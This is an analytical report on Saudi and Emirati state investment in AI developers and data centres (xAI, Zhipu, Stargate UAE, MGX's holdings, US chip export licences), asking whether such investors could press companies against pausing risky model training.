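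In November, Humain signed two loan agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender. One provides up to $293 million for chips that draw about 25 megawatts, and the other provides up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve a gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets the second loan as a bet that electricity will soon be scarcer than chips.

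Humain had spent $3 billion on xAI shares, about ten times the value of the chip loan. At the loan's rate, that would have paid for chips drawing about 250 megawatts, half the capacity of the site planned with xAI, or less if the loan covers only part of the chips' price. This would seem a poor use of the money for a state interested only in building data centres at home, but Humain also needs US licences to import the chips, so a lack of money may not have been what held it back. A stake in an American company might also earn a profit and help Humain secure a tenant for its data centres.

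For now, the Saudi site gives xAI little reason to avoid delaying a training run. xAI trains its models in the United States, so a delay there would idle machines in Saudi Arabia only if the new site were already running. xAI would have more reason to avoid a delay if Humain finished all 500 megawatts of capacity and xAI had promised to pay for it whether or not it used it.

### xAI's safety record

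In March 2023 Musk incorporated xAI and signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. When xAI released Grok in November, it advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Prince Alwaleed's first known investment in an xAI round came six months later, so Grok's lax limits can't have been a concession to him in that round.

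At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI joined other companies in promising to publish rules for handling severe risks from their models. It published a draft in February 2025, said it would finish the rules within three months, and missed that deadline. In July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without the report on safety testing that its main competitors usually publish. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission. xAI published the finished rules and a report on Grok 4 in August.

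Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. On 6 January, during the scandal, xAI announced its $20 billion round, with QIA and MGX among the investors. It then limited image generation on X to paying users, and by mid-January it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then, regulators in several countries had opened inquiries, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. By May, the chatbot's legal risks took up a good deal of SpaceX's prospectus, as Swift (2026) reported in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*.

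The evidence that Gulf investors played a role in these decisions is circumstantial. QIA, MGX and Kingdom Holding owned shares in xAI when it missed its deadline and released Grok 4 without a report. They would have profited from a fast release, but so would every other shareholder, including Musk, who owned far more.

Musk's own views explain the record better. In February 2026 an anonymous former employee told The Verge that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he associated safety with censorship. This is only one person's account, but it matches how Musk has talked about other companies' chatbots. He has also supported restraints on AI when they suited his views. In August 2024, when Kingdom Holding was already a shareholder, he backed a California bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models, which OpenAI opposed.

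Musk has quarrelled with Saudi investors before. In 2018 he announced that he had the funding to take Tesla private, expecting the money to come from PIF. The deal collapsed, and in messages that later came out in court he accused PIF's governor of betraying him. PIF still ended up with more than $20 billion of SpaceX shares. Given this history, it would be surprising if he had rushed out Grok 4 to please QIA.

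Gulf money could have made a difference even without changing Musk's mind. A fund that invests in a company that already takes fewer precautions helps it keep pace with more careful companies, which gives them more reason to hurry. In early 2026, though, xAI could probably have found other investors to replace Humain's 15 percent, perhaps at a lower price.

A better test of Humain's influence would be a delay that Musk wanted and Humain opposed. Musk could win any vote, so Humain would have to use the data centre, the contracts for Grok or its access to the Saudi government as leverage.

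### Saudi money in a Chinese rival

Saudi Arabia's state investors have backed Chinese as well as American AI. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the state oil company Aramco, invested in Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops its own large language models. Gulf News' *Aramco-owned Saudi fund joins $400 million financing for China AI firm Zhipu* called Prosperity7 the first known foreign backer of a major Chinese generative AI company.

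The whole round raised $400 million and valued Zhipu at about $3 billion. Prosperity7 was a minority investor, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Zawya, but it is unclear how much it invested. Zhipu's earlier backers included Alibaba, Tencent and a Chinese state pension reserve.

According to Asia Financial, a person close to the fund told the Financial Times that it invested in Zhipu because Saudi Arabia did not want "Silicon Valley dominating this industry". The source was anonymous, and Zhipu was also a plausible commercial bet. Still, funds seldom volunteer a motive other than profit, and the motive given here was political, to keep a second supplier of AI in business.

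Prosperity7 was still listed as an investor in Zhipu when the company raised another $411 million, according to Caproasia's *China Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI Raised $411 Million*. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies it names. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later. The listing would have let Prosperity7 sell its stake once any restrictions on early investors ended, but it is unclear whether it has.

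Prosperity7, Aramco's venture arm, kept investing in Chinese AI after Zhipu. It led a $73 million round for Spirit AI, a Chinese robotics company, according to DealStreetAsia's *Aramco's Prosperity7 leads $73m financing in China's Spirit AI*. It also invested in an American AI company, Together AI.

Even if Prosperity7 had supplied half of Zhipu's $400 million round, it would have invested less than a tenth of what Humain put into xAI. Saudi Arabia appears to want access to both American and Chinese AI while relying mainly on the United States, where it has most of its money and buys its best chips. Small venture investments are a cheap way to keep the Chinese option open. A larger commitment to China could endanger Humain's chip licences, and therefore the data centres it has promised to xAI and others.

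## The Stargate data centres and US chip licences

The US government had already used its control over advanced technology to pull Abu Dhabi's G42 away from China. G42 had ties with Chinese technology firms, and American officials feared that China could get US technology through it. In late 2023 G42 announced that it would cut those ties, sell its investments in China and switch to non-Chinese equipment, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Microsoft bought a stake in the company a few months later.

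### Microsoft's stake in G42

In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 and got more control than Gulf investors have in American AI companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). No Gulf fund has a comparable seat at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Microsoft (2024) also announced an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", a binding contract with G42 drafted in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It committed both companies to rules on security, trade and responsible AI. A private company took on part of a regulator's job, monitoring a foreign firm's use of sensitive technology. Middle East AI News approved, and saw Smith's seat as an assurance to Washington that G42 would respect its limits on dealings with China. The arrangement's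 weakness is that Microsoft profits when G42 grows, so it has little reason to report a problem that would lose G42 its access to chips.

Microsoft later put its total spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, and said the US and UAE governments had both encouraged the effort. The US Commerce Department licensed chips for it. Under President Biden, Microsoft brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model used as a unit of measurement. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400.

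### MGX and the American Stargate

Stargate began as a plan to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, with a target of $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX were to provide the initial equity. SoftBank took charge of finances and OpenAI of operations. MGX had no announced role beyond investing, and the partners did not publish the size of its contribution.

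MGX had bought its first OpenAI shares three months earlier, so it would now own part of both Stargate, which would own the data centres, and OpenAI, which would rent them. If OpenAI slowed down and left machines idle, MGX could lose on both holdings. The UAE as a state gained a place in a project that the American president had personally championed, four months before it needed his approval for a data centre at home.

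### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would cover ten square miles and draw 5 gigawatts of power. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such site outside the United States. The first gigawatt became Stargate UAE. G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Cisco supplies the networking, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi to host 5-gigawatt AI campus*. Nvidia and SoftBank are the other partners.

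The Commerce Department announced that the campus's computing power was reserved for American hyperscalers (the giant cloud companies) and other cloud providers approved by the governments. From Abu Dhabi, these companies could offer fast service to nearly half the world's population. But Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described the first gigawatt as national infrastructure for the UAE, large enough to connect every government agency and business there to the most advanced AI models. Both descriptions can be true if Emirati organisations rent the machines through American companies. But calling the campus national infrastructure creates an expectation that those models will be available, and a cloud company can still ration access to its newest one.

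None of this capacity was known to be operating by late October 2026. G42's data centre developer, Khazna, had said in September that it would deliver the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the planned campus. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described it as expected within the year.

The rest of the campus may not be built as originally planned. War between the United States and Iran began in February 2026, and in March Iranian attacks damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Iran's armed forces then named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). They said the first gigawatt, which costs $30 billion, would go ahead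 with more protection, while the other four would probably be spread around the country, partly underground. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

### What each government promised

The UAE can supply land, electricity and money for these data centres, but not the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best ones, and since 2023 exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send them to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different limits. The Trump administration dropped that rule two days before the president unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi. The older licence requirement stayed in force, so the US government kept its bargaining power.

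The Straits Times reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for chips. The White House described the investment as a promise that Emirati investors would build, finance or buy into US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced "dual investments", with one data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati money for Stargate in the United States.

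At $30 billion a gigawatt, matching the whole 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $150 billion, roughly a ninth of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE promised in March 2025 to invest across the American economy over ten years. The UAE reaffirmed that promise in March 2026, while under Iranian attack, according to *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026).

It is unclear how much of this money would have been invested without the agreement. MGX was already funding the American Stargate when the governments agreed on matching, and it was looking for other AI investments anyway. If its existing projects count towards the match, the UAE secured its chips partly through investments it would have made for profit. Because the same investment can earn a return and help secure a licence, the fund itself doesn't need to decide whether its motive is commercial or political.

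### The first licences

The United States was slow to approve the chip exports. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the first approvals under the agreement covered American companies' projects in the UAE but not G42, and that the approvals followed Emirati plans to match the investment dollar for dollar. In November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimated that these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country.

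G42 had hoped for 100,000 chips a year and got about a third of that number. At Just Security's rate of 350 chips per megawatt, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would need 70,000 chips and a full 5-gigawatt campus would need 1.75 million. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* had put the likely number for the part due in 2026 at 100,000. American partners' licences can cover some of these chips, so G42's own allowance does not limit the site's total.

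The department attached security and reporting requirements to the November approvals. It had also reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges before it authorised any sales. This is fairly direct evidence that chip sales were linked to investment, and it comes from the American side, where officials had little need to hide the link. Just Security noted that before the approvals Sheikh Tahnoon had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Outsiders can't tell how much weight officials gave to the pledges, the security terms or the president's family business.

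Nvidia's first shipments for G42 became public in May 2026, six months after the licence. Just Security wrote in July that only a "first batch" of unknown size had arrived. Disputes between US agencies had held up exports, and Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated.

### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published a list of buyers in the UAE that can now receive advanced chips without a licence. Exports of these chips to the UAE still generally need one. The table is based on the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

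| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for advanced chips | Further terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 | Must become US companies by then or apply again |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | No expiry date |
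| MGX | Needed | BIS intends to review applications "favorably" |
| Other companies | Needed | May apply to join the list |

In May 2025 the governments had described computing power reserved for approved cloud companies, but fourteen months later the Emirati armed forces could buy the chips outright. BIS gave investment as one reason, but it also cited the UAE's export control system and military cooperation, including the country's help in the war with Iran.

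The most unusual term concerns G42. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, BIS did not define what it means for the two companies to "become US companies". Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. That would be a large concession from a company whose chairman is the president's brother, and it would give US regulators much more control over it than a change of registered address would.

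The sentence about MGX drew the most political criticism. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. It also notes that MGX had used a digital currency linked to the Trump family for another investment. BIS's promise matters for the matching bargain too, because MGX invests Abu Dhabi's money in American AI and now has the US government's goodwill when it wants to send chips to the UAE.

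Anthropic is not on the list. It had opposed large training centres in the Gulf, and it was in a legal dispute with the administration when BIS wrote the rule. Either could explain the omission, or Anthropic may never have asked to be included.

### Saudi Arabia's version

Saudi Arabia made a similar exchange with fewer published terms. In 2025 it promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the figure to almost $1 trillion when he visited Washington that November. The Commerce Department announced the same week that it had approved chips for Humain. The pledge covers the whole economy, and no matching formula for data centres is known.

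Humain had advertised 600,000 chips over three years, so the approval covered about a sixth of an average year's supply. Humain received at least some of the approved chips in December 2025. The July rule did not extend to Saudi Arabia, and Just Security expected the kingdom to ask for the same treatment. Until Washington grants it, US officials can set terms for each shipment to Humain, including any for the data centre that Humain has planned with xAI.

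Plans remain far ahead of deliveries. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* put planned AI computing in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8 to 10 gigawatts in total, with Humain aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues) reported that Humain was preparing in September 2026 to raise an initial $2.5 billion from outside investors. That would pay for about 80 megawatts at Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt.

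### Whether the deals bind the Gulf or strengthen it

Supporters of the exports argue that countries running their AI on American chips and cloud services will find it hard to switch suppliers. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI when the deals were announced, warned that refusing the Gulf states would push them towards China. BIS called the July rule a way to give trusted buyers secure access. Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, went further and said the new status would strengthen AI security. His endorsement was to be expected, since Core42 is one of the two Emirati firms on the list.

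Some evidence supports this view. G42 announced a break with its Chinese suppliers before it had a large supply of American chips, when Washington could still refuse them. But the dependence weakens once the chips arrive, because a data centre full of Nvidia processors works for years whatever its owner's foreign policy. The owner will still want the next generation of chips, though.

Just Security took the opposite view, arguing that the administration had given away control over computing power, perhaps one of America's most valuable strategic assets, without any visible new concession on the UAE's relations with China or Russia. The promise to cut AI ties with China dates from the earlier bargain. Just Security expected the UAE to gain influence over American AI policy. It also feared that Chinese companies would use Emirati data centres remotely and that the weights of advanced models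 would be harder to protect there.

The rule's text partly supports this. G42 doesn't need licences for now, so BIS can no longer attach conditions to them. But Just Security's phrase "near-unfettered access" is too strong. The exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on the list, and BIS kept its general restrictions on dangerous uses and users. G42's exemption also lasts only nine months. The government agencies' exemption has no such end date, so it gives up more control than G42's does.

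The companies can also be seen as instruments of US policy, although that term suggests that the government chose the aim and they merely carried it out. Microsoft and OpenAI also wanted customers in the Gulf, and their commercial plans there needed official permission. Still, the companies come close to agreeing with the description. OpenAI wrote that it had developed Stargate UAE "in close coordination with the U.S. government", and described the programme behind it as a way to help other governments build AI capability in coordination with Washington. Microsoft's contract with G42 is an even clearer case, because Microsoft accepted duties that served American security policy.

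A better test would be a project that a company keeps for political reasons after it stops making commercial sense, and the war may have produced one. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security modelled a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs excluding the computers, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year, which would be $150 million a year for a $30 billion cluster. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE earns less than one in the United States.

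Fattah and colleagues reported that OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites but stayed in Abu Dhabi. This is consistent with promises between governments keeping it there, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hesitate before leaving, whatever the US government wanted. The first 200 megawatts were close to completion, so the partners had already spent much of the money. Lee reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) that by November Abu Dhabi was both a growing customer and a possible source of new funds.

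### What a slower company would upset

If OpenAI postponed training its next model for three months because of the model's risks, Stargate UAE and OpenAI's other agreements in Abu Dhabi could continue with the existing models. The American sites would be affected more, because OpenAI needs them for training. If it slowed construction there, Emirati investors would have fewer Stargate projects in which to keep their matching promise, though they could still keep it by financing data centres for other companies. The Commerce Department, which pressed them to keep the promise, might also object.

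Withholding a model would cause more trouble. OpenAI might decide that its most capable model was too dangerous to run in Abu Dhabi because the weights could be stolen or a government customer might misuse it. The UAE would then be denied the access to the most advanced models that Ellison had advertised. Unlike a purely commercial landlord, who could only sue, Sheikh Tahnoon could object directly to the White House.

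No such case is on record. The nearest evidence is the slow delivery of chips in 2025 and 2026, which frustrated Emirati leaders until the US administration relaxed its rules. This suggests that delays strain diplomatic relations and that the administration is sensitive to the strain. But the US government caused that delay, not a company acting out of caution, and the war gave the administration a separate reason to reward the UAE. OpenAI's retreat from other foreign sites is evidence to the contrary, since it shows that the company can disappoint a host country, at least one that isn't also funding it.

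### Licences as a way to enforce limits

There is better evidence for the other effect, that licensing gives the government a means of control. Washington used its power over chips to get G42 to break with China, limit G42 to a third of the chips it wanted, and attach security and reporting duties to the chips it approved. It also kept two of the world's richest states waiting for most of a year. It could in principle use the same power to require safety tests or to stop a Gulf company from training a model above a certain size.

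The conditions that officials have described for chip export licences concern theft, diversion to China and investment. None requires a company to hold back a model because it is dangerous. Export licences also don't cover chips used in the United States, so OpenAI doesn't need one to train in Texas. To slow the leading American companies, the government would have to use other powers, such as those behind the order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

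Chip licences could help keep a pause from being undercut abroad. If American companies agreed to stop training larger models for six months, they would worry about anyone else with enough chips to catch up. Just Security wrote that the best chips could allow G42 and Humain to train frontier models of their own. Washington could make a pause easier for the American companies to accept by denying export licences for those chips while it lasted. It could act quickly because the law lets BIS change these rules without the usual public notice and comment. But it could not take back chips that had already arrived, so each large delivery would make the threat of withholding more a little weaker.

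The matching bargain also gives Washington a reason not to use this power, because blocking a shipment puts Emirati investment in American data centres at risk. By July 2026 the US government had chosen to make shipments easier. An administration that wanted fewer limits on military use, as this one did in its dispute with Anthropic, could also use the same power to punish a company that refused to loosen its limits, by taking it off the list.

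G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027. If G42 has not become an American company by then, BIS will have to decide whether to renew the exemption and on what terms. Those terms could, for the first time, limit what G42 may train.

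## MGX's holdings in data centres, TikTok and Binance

MGX's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI carry almost no power, but those companies set the terms, so MGX's other purchases are better evidence of what it would choose for itself. Its first fund holds stakes in OpenAI, SpaceX, TikTok, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and two data centre companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. MGX also owns part of another data centre company, Aligned, and is planning a large campus in France.

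### Aligned Data Centers

In September 2024, MGX, Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock founded what is now the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), which invests in data centres. Nvidia and the frontier model developer xAI joined later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Groups including BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI join forces*.

The partnership's first purchase was Aligned, a data centre developer in Dallas. AIP, MGX and BlackRock's infrastructure business announced in October 2025 that they would buy all of Aligned from funds managed by the financial group Macquarie (Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025)). They completed the purchase on 21 July 2026, valuing Aligned at about $40 billion including debt, and committed another $5 billion for expansion. Aligned Data Centers (2026) put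 its capacity at more than 6.4 gigawatts across 51 campuses in the United States and Latin America. That is more than the capacity planned for the whole Abu Dhabi campus, but it includes sites Aligned has yet to build.

MGX owns part of Aligned directly and part through AIP, but its total stake is unclear. Its partners limit what it could do with the company, because BlackRock invests for clients who want returns and would have little patience with Aligned being run for Abu Dhabi's political benefit. The existing managers stayed on, and the buyers promised Aligned "operational independence".

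### What a landlord can do to a tenant

A data centre landlord typically supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and the tenant brings the chips. The tenant is often a cloud company that rents its machines to an AI developer, in which case the landlord has no contract with the developer. It is unclear whether any of the developers MGX owns shares in use Aligned's sites.

Large tenants usually sign leases of ten years or more. Until the lease ends, the landlord can't evict or replace a tenant that pays its rent and keeps to the terms. A landlord could physically cut off the electricity, but the tenant would sue, and other customers would hesitate to rent from that landlord again.

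A long lease also puts the cost of a pause on the tenant. Suppose a developer rents 100 megawatts for 15 years at $15 million a month, then stops training for three months because of a model's risks. It still owes $45 million in rent, which gives it a reason to keep the machines running. The landlord loses nothing, so it has no financial reason to object to the pause. If MGX owned 1 percent of that developer, its share of the wasted rent would be $450,000, but as part-owner of the landlord it would still be collecting rent.

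A landlord has more power when a tenant wants to renew or expand. Sites with a large grid connection are scarce, so their owners can choose between an AI developer and its rival. An owner who wanted to punish a cautious company could do it then, if the other owners agreed and the company had nowhere else to go.

An industry-wide slowdown would hurt a data-centre landlord much more than a pause by one tenant. A law that made every developer train fewer models would leave some of Aligned's planned buildings empty. MGX therefore has a financial reason to oppose such a law, but this is ordinary corporate pressure, because BlackRock and everyone else who builds data centres have the same reason.

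Data-centre landlords can also see how much power a tenant draws, and a long drop might reveal that a training run had stopped. Abu Dhabi could find out this way only if Aligned's managers passed a customer's data to an owner, and nothing suggests that they have.

### The French campus

State aims are easier to see in MGX's French venture. In May 2025, at an investment summit in Versailles, MGX announced a joint venture with the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral, a French developer of language models. They planned a campus near Paris that would eventually reach 1.4 gigawatts, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). Linklaters, the law firm that advised Bpifrance, traced the project to AI cooperation agreements that the French and Emirati presidents had supported.

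The French grid operator RTE agreed in January 2026 to supply the Fouju site with 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and a second stage of 700 megawatts before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). Even if the second stage is in addition to the first, the two cover only about two thirds of the original plan. By June the partners had expanded the plan to include a second site and up to 3 gigawatts across France, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026).

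Mistral will get priority access to the computing power, Varghese wrote. The terms of that priority affect how easily Mistral could pause. It could lose capacity to a competitor during a pause if it has only the first chance to rent each block of machines, but it would lose little by waiting if the partners reserve capacity for it without charge. It is unclear from the published accounts which arrangement applies.

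The announcement of the grid contract described the campus as serving Europe's digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. That is slightly odd for a project with an Emirati fund and an American chipmaker as partners, although France has secured computing power for its own developer and Abu Dhabi accepted second place in the queue. MGX may simply expect a good return. It also gains a role in a project that matters to the French government, and it has helped one more company compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

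### A board seat at TikTok

MGX has the kind of formal role in TikTok's US business that it lacks at AI developers. A US law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the business or face a ban. In January 2026 the business passed to a joint venture in which MGX, Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake each own 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent.

MGX's chief strategy and safety officer, David Scott, is one of seven directors of TikTok's US joint venture and sits on its security committee, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. TechInformed reported that ByteDance may also choose one director, but the White House's terms bar it from the security committee. The venture holds the data of more than 200 million Americans, retrains the algorithm that picks their videos, and decides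 what content to remove. It also reviews the app's source code with help from Oracle.

A director from MGX therefore helps oversee the security of an important American technology business. No Gulf fund is known to have a comparable role at OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX.

Price explains part of the difference. The deal valued TikTok's US business at about $14 billion. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) called that extremely low for its earnings. At that price, a 15 percent stake cost about $2.1 billion, which would have bought less than 0.2 percent of OpenAI in its autumn 2026 round. A cheap, profitable company would also have appealed to an investor with no interest in politics.

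US government support explains much of the rest. The Trump administration had encouraged MGX to join the buyers, according to a person quoted anonymously in Bloomberg's *Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX Weigh 45% TikTok Stake, Board Seats* (2025). The administration wanted the Chinese owner out and was content to include a company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser. Some Americans might find that surprising, given the reports linking him to surveillance through the messaging app ToTok. But Scott is one of seven directors and can't decide anything alone, and his committee seat doesn't by itself give him access to users' messages. Oracle stores the user data.

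The TikTok deal shows that MGX has no general policy of staying passive. It accepted a board seat and a security role when its stake was large and the US government approved. AI developers' rules and the small size of MGX's stakes better explain why it has no such rights at those companies. MGX would probably be interested if a struggling developer offered it a 15 percent stake and a board seat.

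### Paying for Binance with USD1

In March 2025 MGX agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, for a minority stake. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had resigned as chief executive in 2023 as part of a $4.3 billion settlement with the US government over illicit finance, according to Semafor's *Trump-linked stablecoin used in $2B Abu Dhabi Binance investment* (2025).

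The method of payment drew more controversy than the investment. On 1 May, at a conference in Dubai, Zach Witkoff announced that MGX would pay in USD1, a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company (Bloomberg's *Trump-Tied Stablecoin Used for MGX’s $2 Billion Binance Deal* (2025)). Witkoff co-founded World Liberty and is the son of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East. Eric Trump was on the same panel. The $2 billion went to Binance, although ABC News' *Trump-linked crypto venture World Liberty Trust granted bank status* (2026) later described it as an investment in World Liberty.

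USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token that the issuer promises to exchange for one dollar. The issuer invests buyers' dollars in safe assets such as short-term government debt and normally keeps the interest until someone redeems the token. At 4 percent, $2 billion in reserves earns $80 million a year. The Trump family's entity claimed about 60 percent of World Liberty's holding company at the time, so its share could have been up to $48 million a year before costs, for as long as Binance or later owners kept the tokens. Fortune (2025) found the real figure hard to establish because the companies disclosed so little.

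In May, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley asked World Liberty about the payment. Its lawyers replied that without USD1 the companies would probably have used Emirati dirhams, and that the token had kept the transaction in dollars. In a letter to MGX and Binance on 10 June, Warren and Merkley (2025) asked why the companies had picked a new currency with no track record, and whether they had done so to "curry favor" with Trump. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, has said that MGX chose USD1 and that Binance gave no special treatment, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026).

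MGX may have chosen USD1 for commercial reasons, such as good terms from World Liberty, but older and much larger stablecoins were available. The choice is some of the best evidence that MGX considers politics as well as returns. But it is weak evidence that MGX would give up returns for politics, because paying with a token worth a dollar costs about the same as paying a dollar.

### The stake in World Liberty

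The senators did not mention an earlier deal, which was still secret. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, the Abu Dhabi company Aryam Investment 1 had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed just over a year later that Sheikh Tahnoon backed the buyer. Weiss (2026) wrote that two of the sheikh's lieutenants had signed the contract. MGX was not the buyer, and it is unclear whether the money was the sheikh's own or the state's.

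Jaramillo, in *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company*, reported that World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, confirmed the investment to CNN. According to WLFireside (2026), in *State of WLFI*, a newsletter critical of the company, World Liberty also told a federal court in August 2026 that its chain of owners included two investment vehicles traceable to the UAE. It was arguing that the court had no jurisdiction over a lawsuit against it.

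Other details come from the Journal's sources and the company documents it obtained. Trump family entities received $187 million of a first $250 million payment, and at least $31 million was due to go to entities linked to the Witkoffs (Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026)). Crypto News Australia's *UAE-Backed Fund Bought 49% of Trump-Linked Crypto Firm* adds that executives of G42, which was then seeking American chips, received seats on World Liberty's board.

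That the money bought access to those chips is an inference, and it rests largely on the order of events.

| Date | Event | Time since the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49 percent of World Liberty | |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will pay for Binance in USD1 | 3½ months |
| 13 May 2025 | The Trump administration drops Biden's AI Diffusion Rule | 4 months |
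| 15 May 2025 | The US and UAE presidents unveil the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 months |
| November 2025 | The Commerce Department approves up to 35,000 chips for G42 | 10 months |
| 10 July 2026 | G42 and Emirati government agencies no longer need licences | 18 months |

The sequence of events could reflect an exchange of favours or ordinary diplomacy. The UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the administration wanted American companies to sell abroad. If Sheikh Tahnoon paid for chips in January 2025, he waited a long time for them, and the first licence covered about a third of what G42 had hoped for each year.

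Saudi Arabia, which has no known stake in World Liberty, is a rough comparison. The Saudi company Humain's approval in November 2025 was for the same number of chips as G42's, which is evidence against the World Liberty deal having made the difference. A July 2026 rule treated the UAE much better than Saudi Arabia, as would be expected if there had been an exchange of favours. But the Commerce Department attributed the rule partly to Emirati help in the war with Iran.

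World Liberty and the White House deny any exchange. Wachsman called a link between the deal and the chips "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had been involved in the sale. The White House says there are no conflicts of interest because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust, but this is a weak safeguard since the children also run the business. Trump was less categorical when 60 Minutes asked him in November 2026 whether foreign investors were buying influence through the company, saying he didn't know, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence* (2026).

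Investigators have had little power to check. House Oversight Democrats were still in the minority when they published *Professionalized Corruption* (2026), a long attack on the Trump family's cryptocurrency businesses. In October a shareholder of Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, sued Trump, World Liberty and Steve Witkoff over both Emirati deals. The shareholder alleges that they broke the Constitution's ban on payments from foreign governments, and World Liberty replied that it follows US law (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which will let their committees demand records. Messages about chips between the buyers, World Liberty and US officials would be far better evidence than the timing of events. Even WLFireside concedes that the payment in USD1 doesn't prove anybody bought anything.

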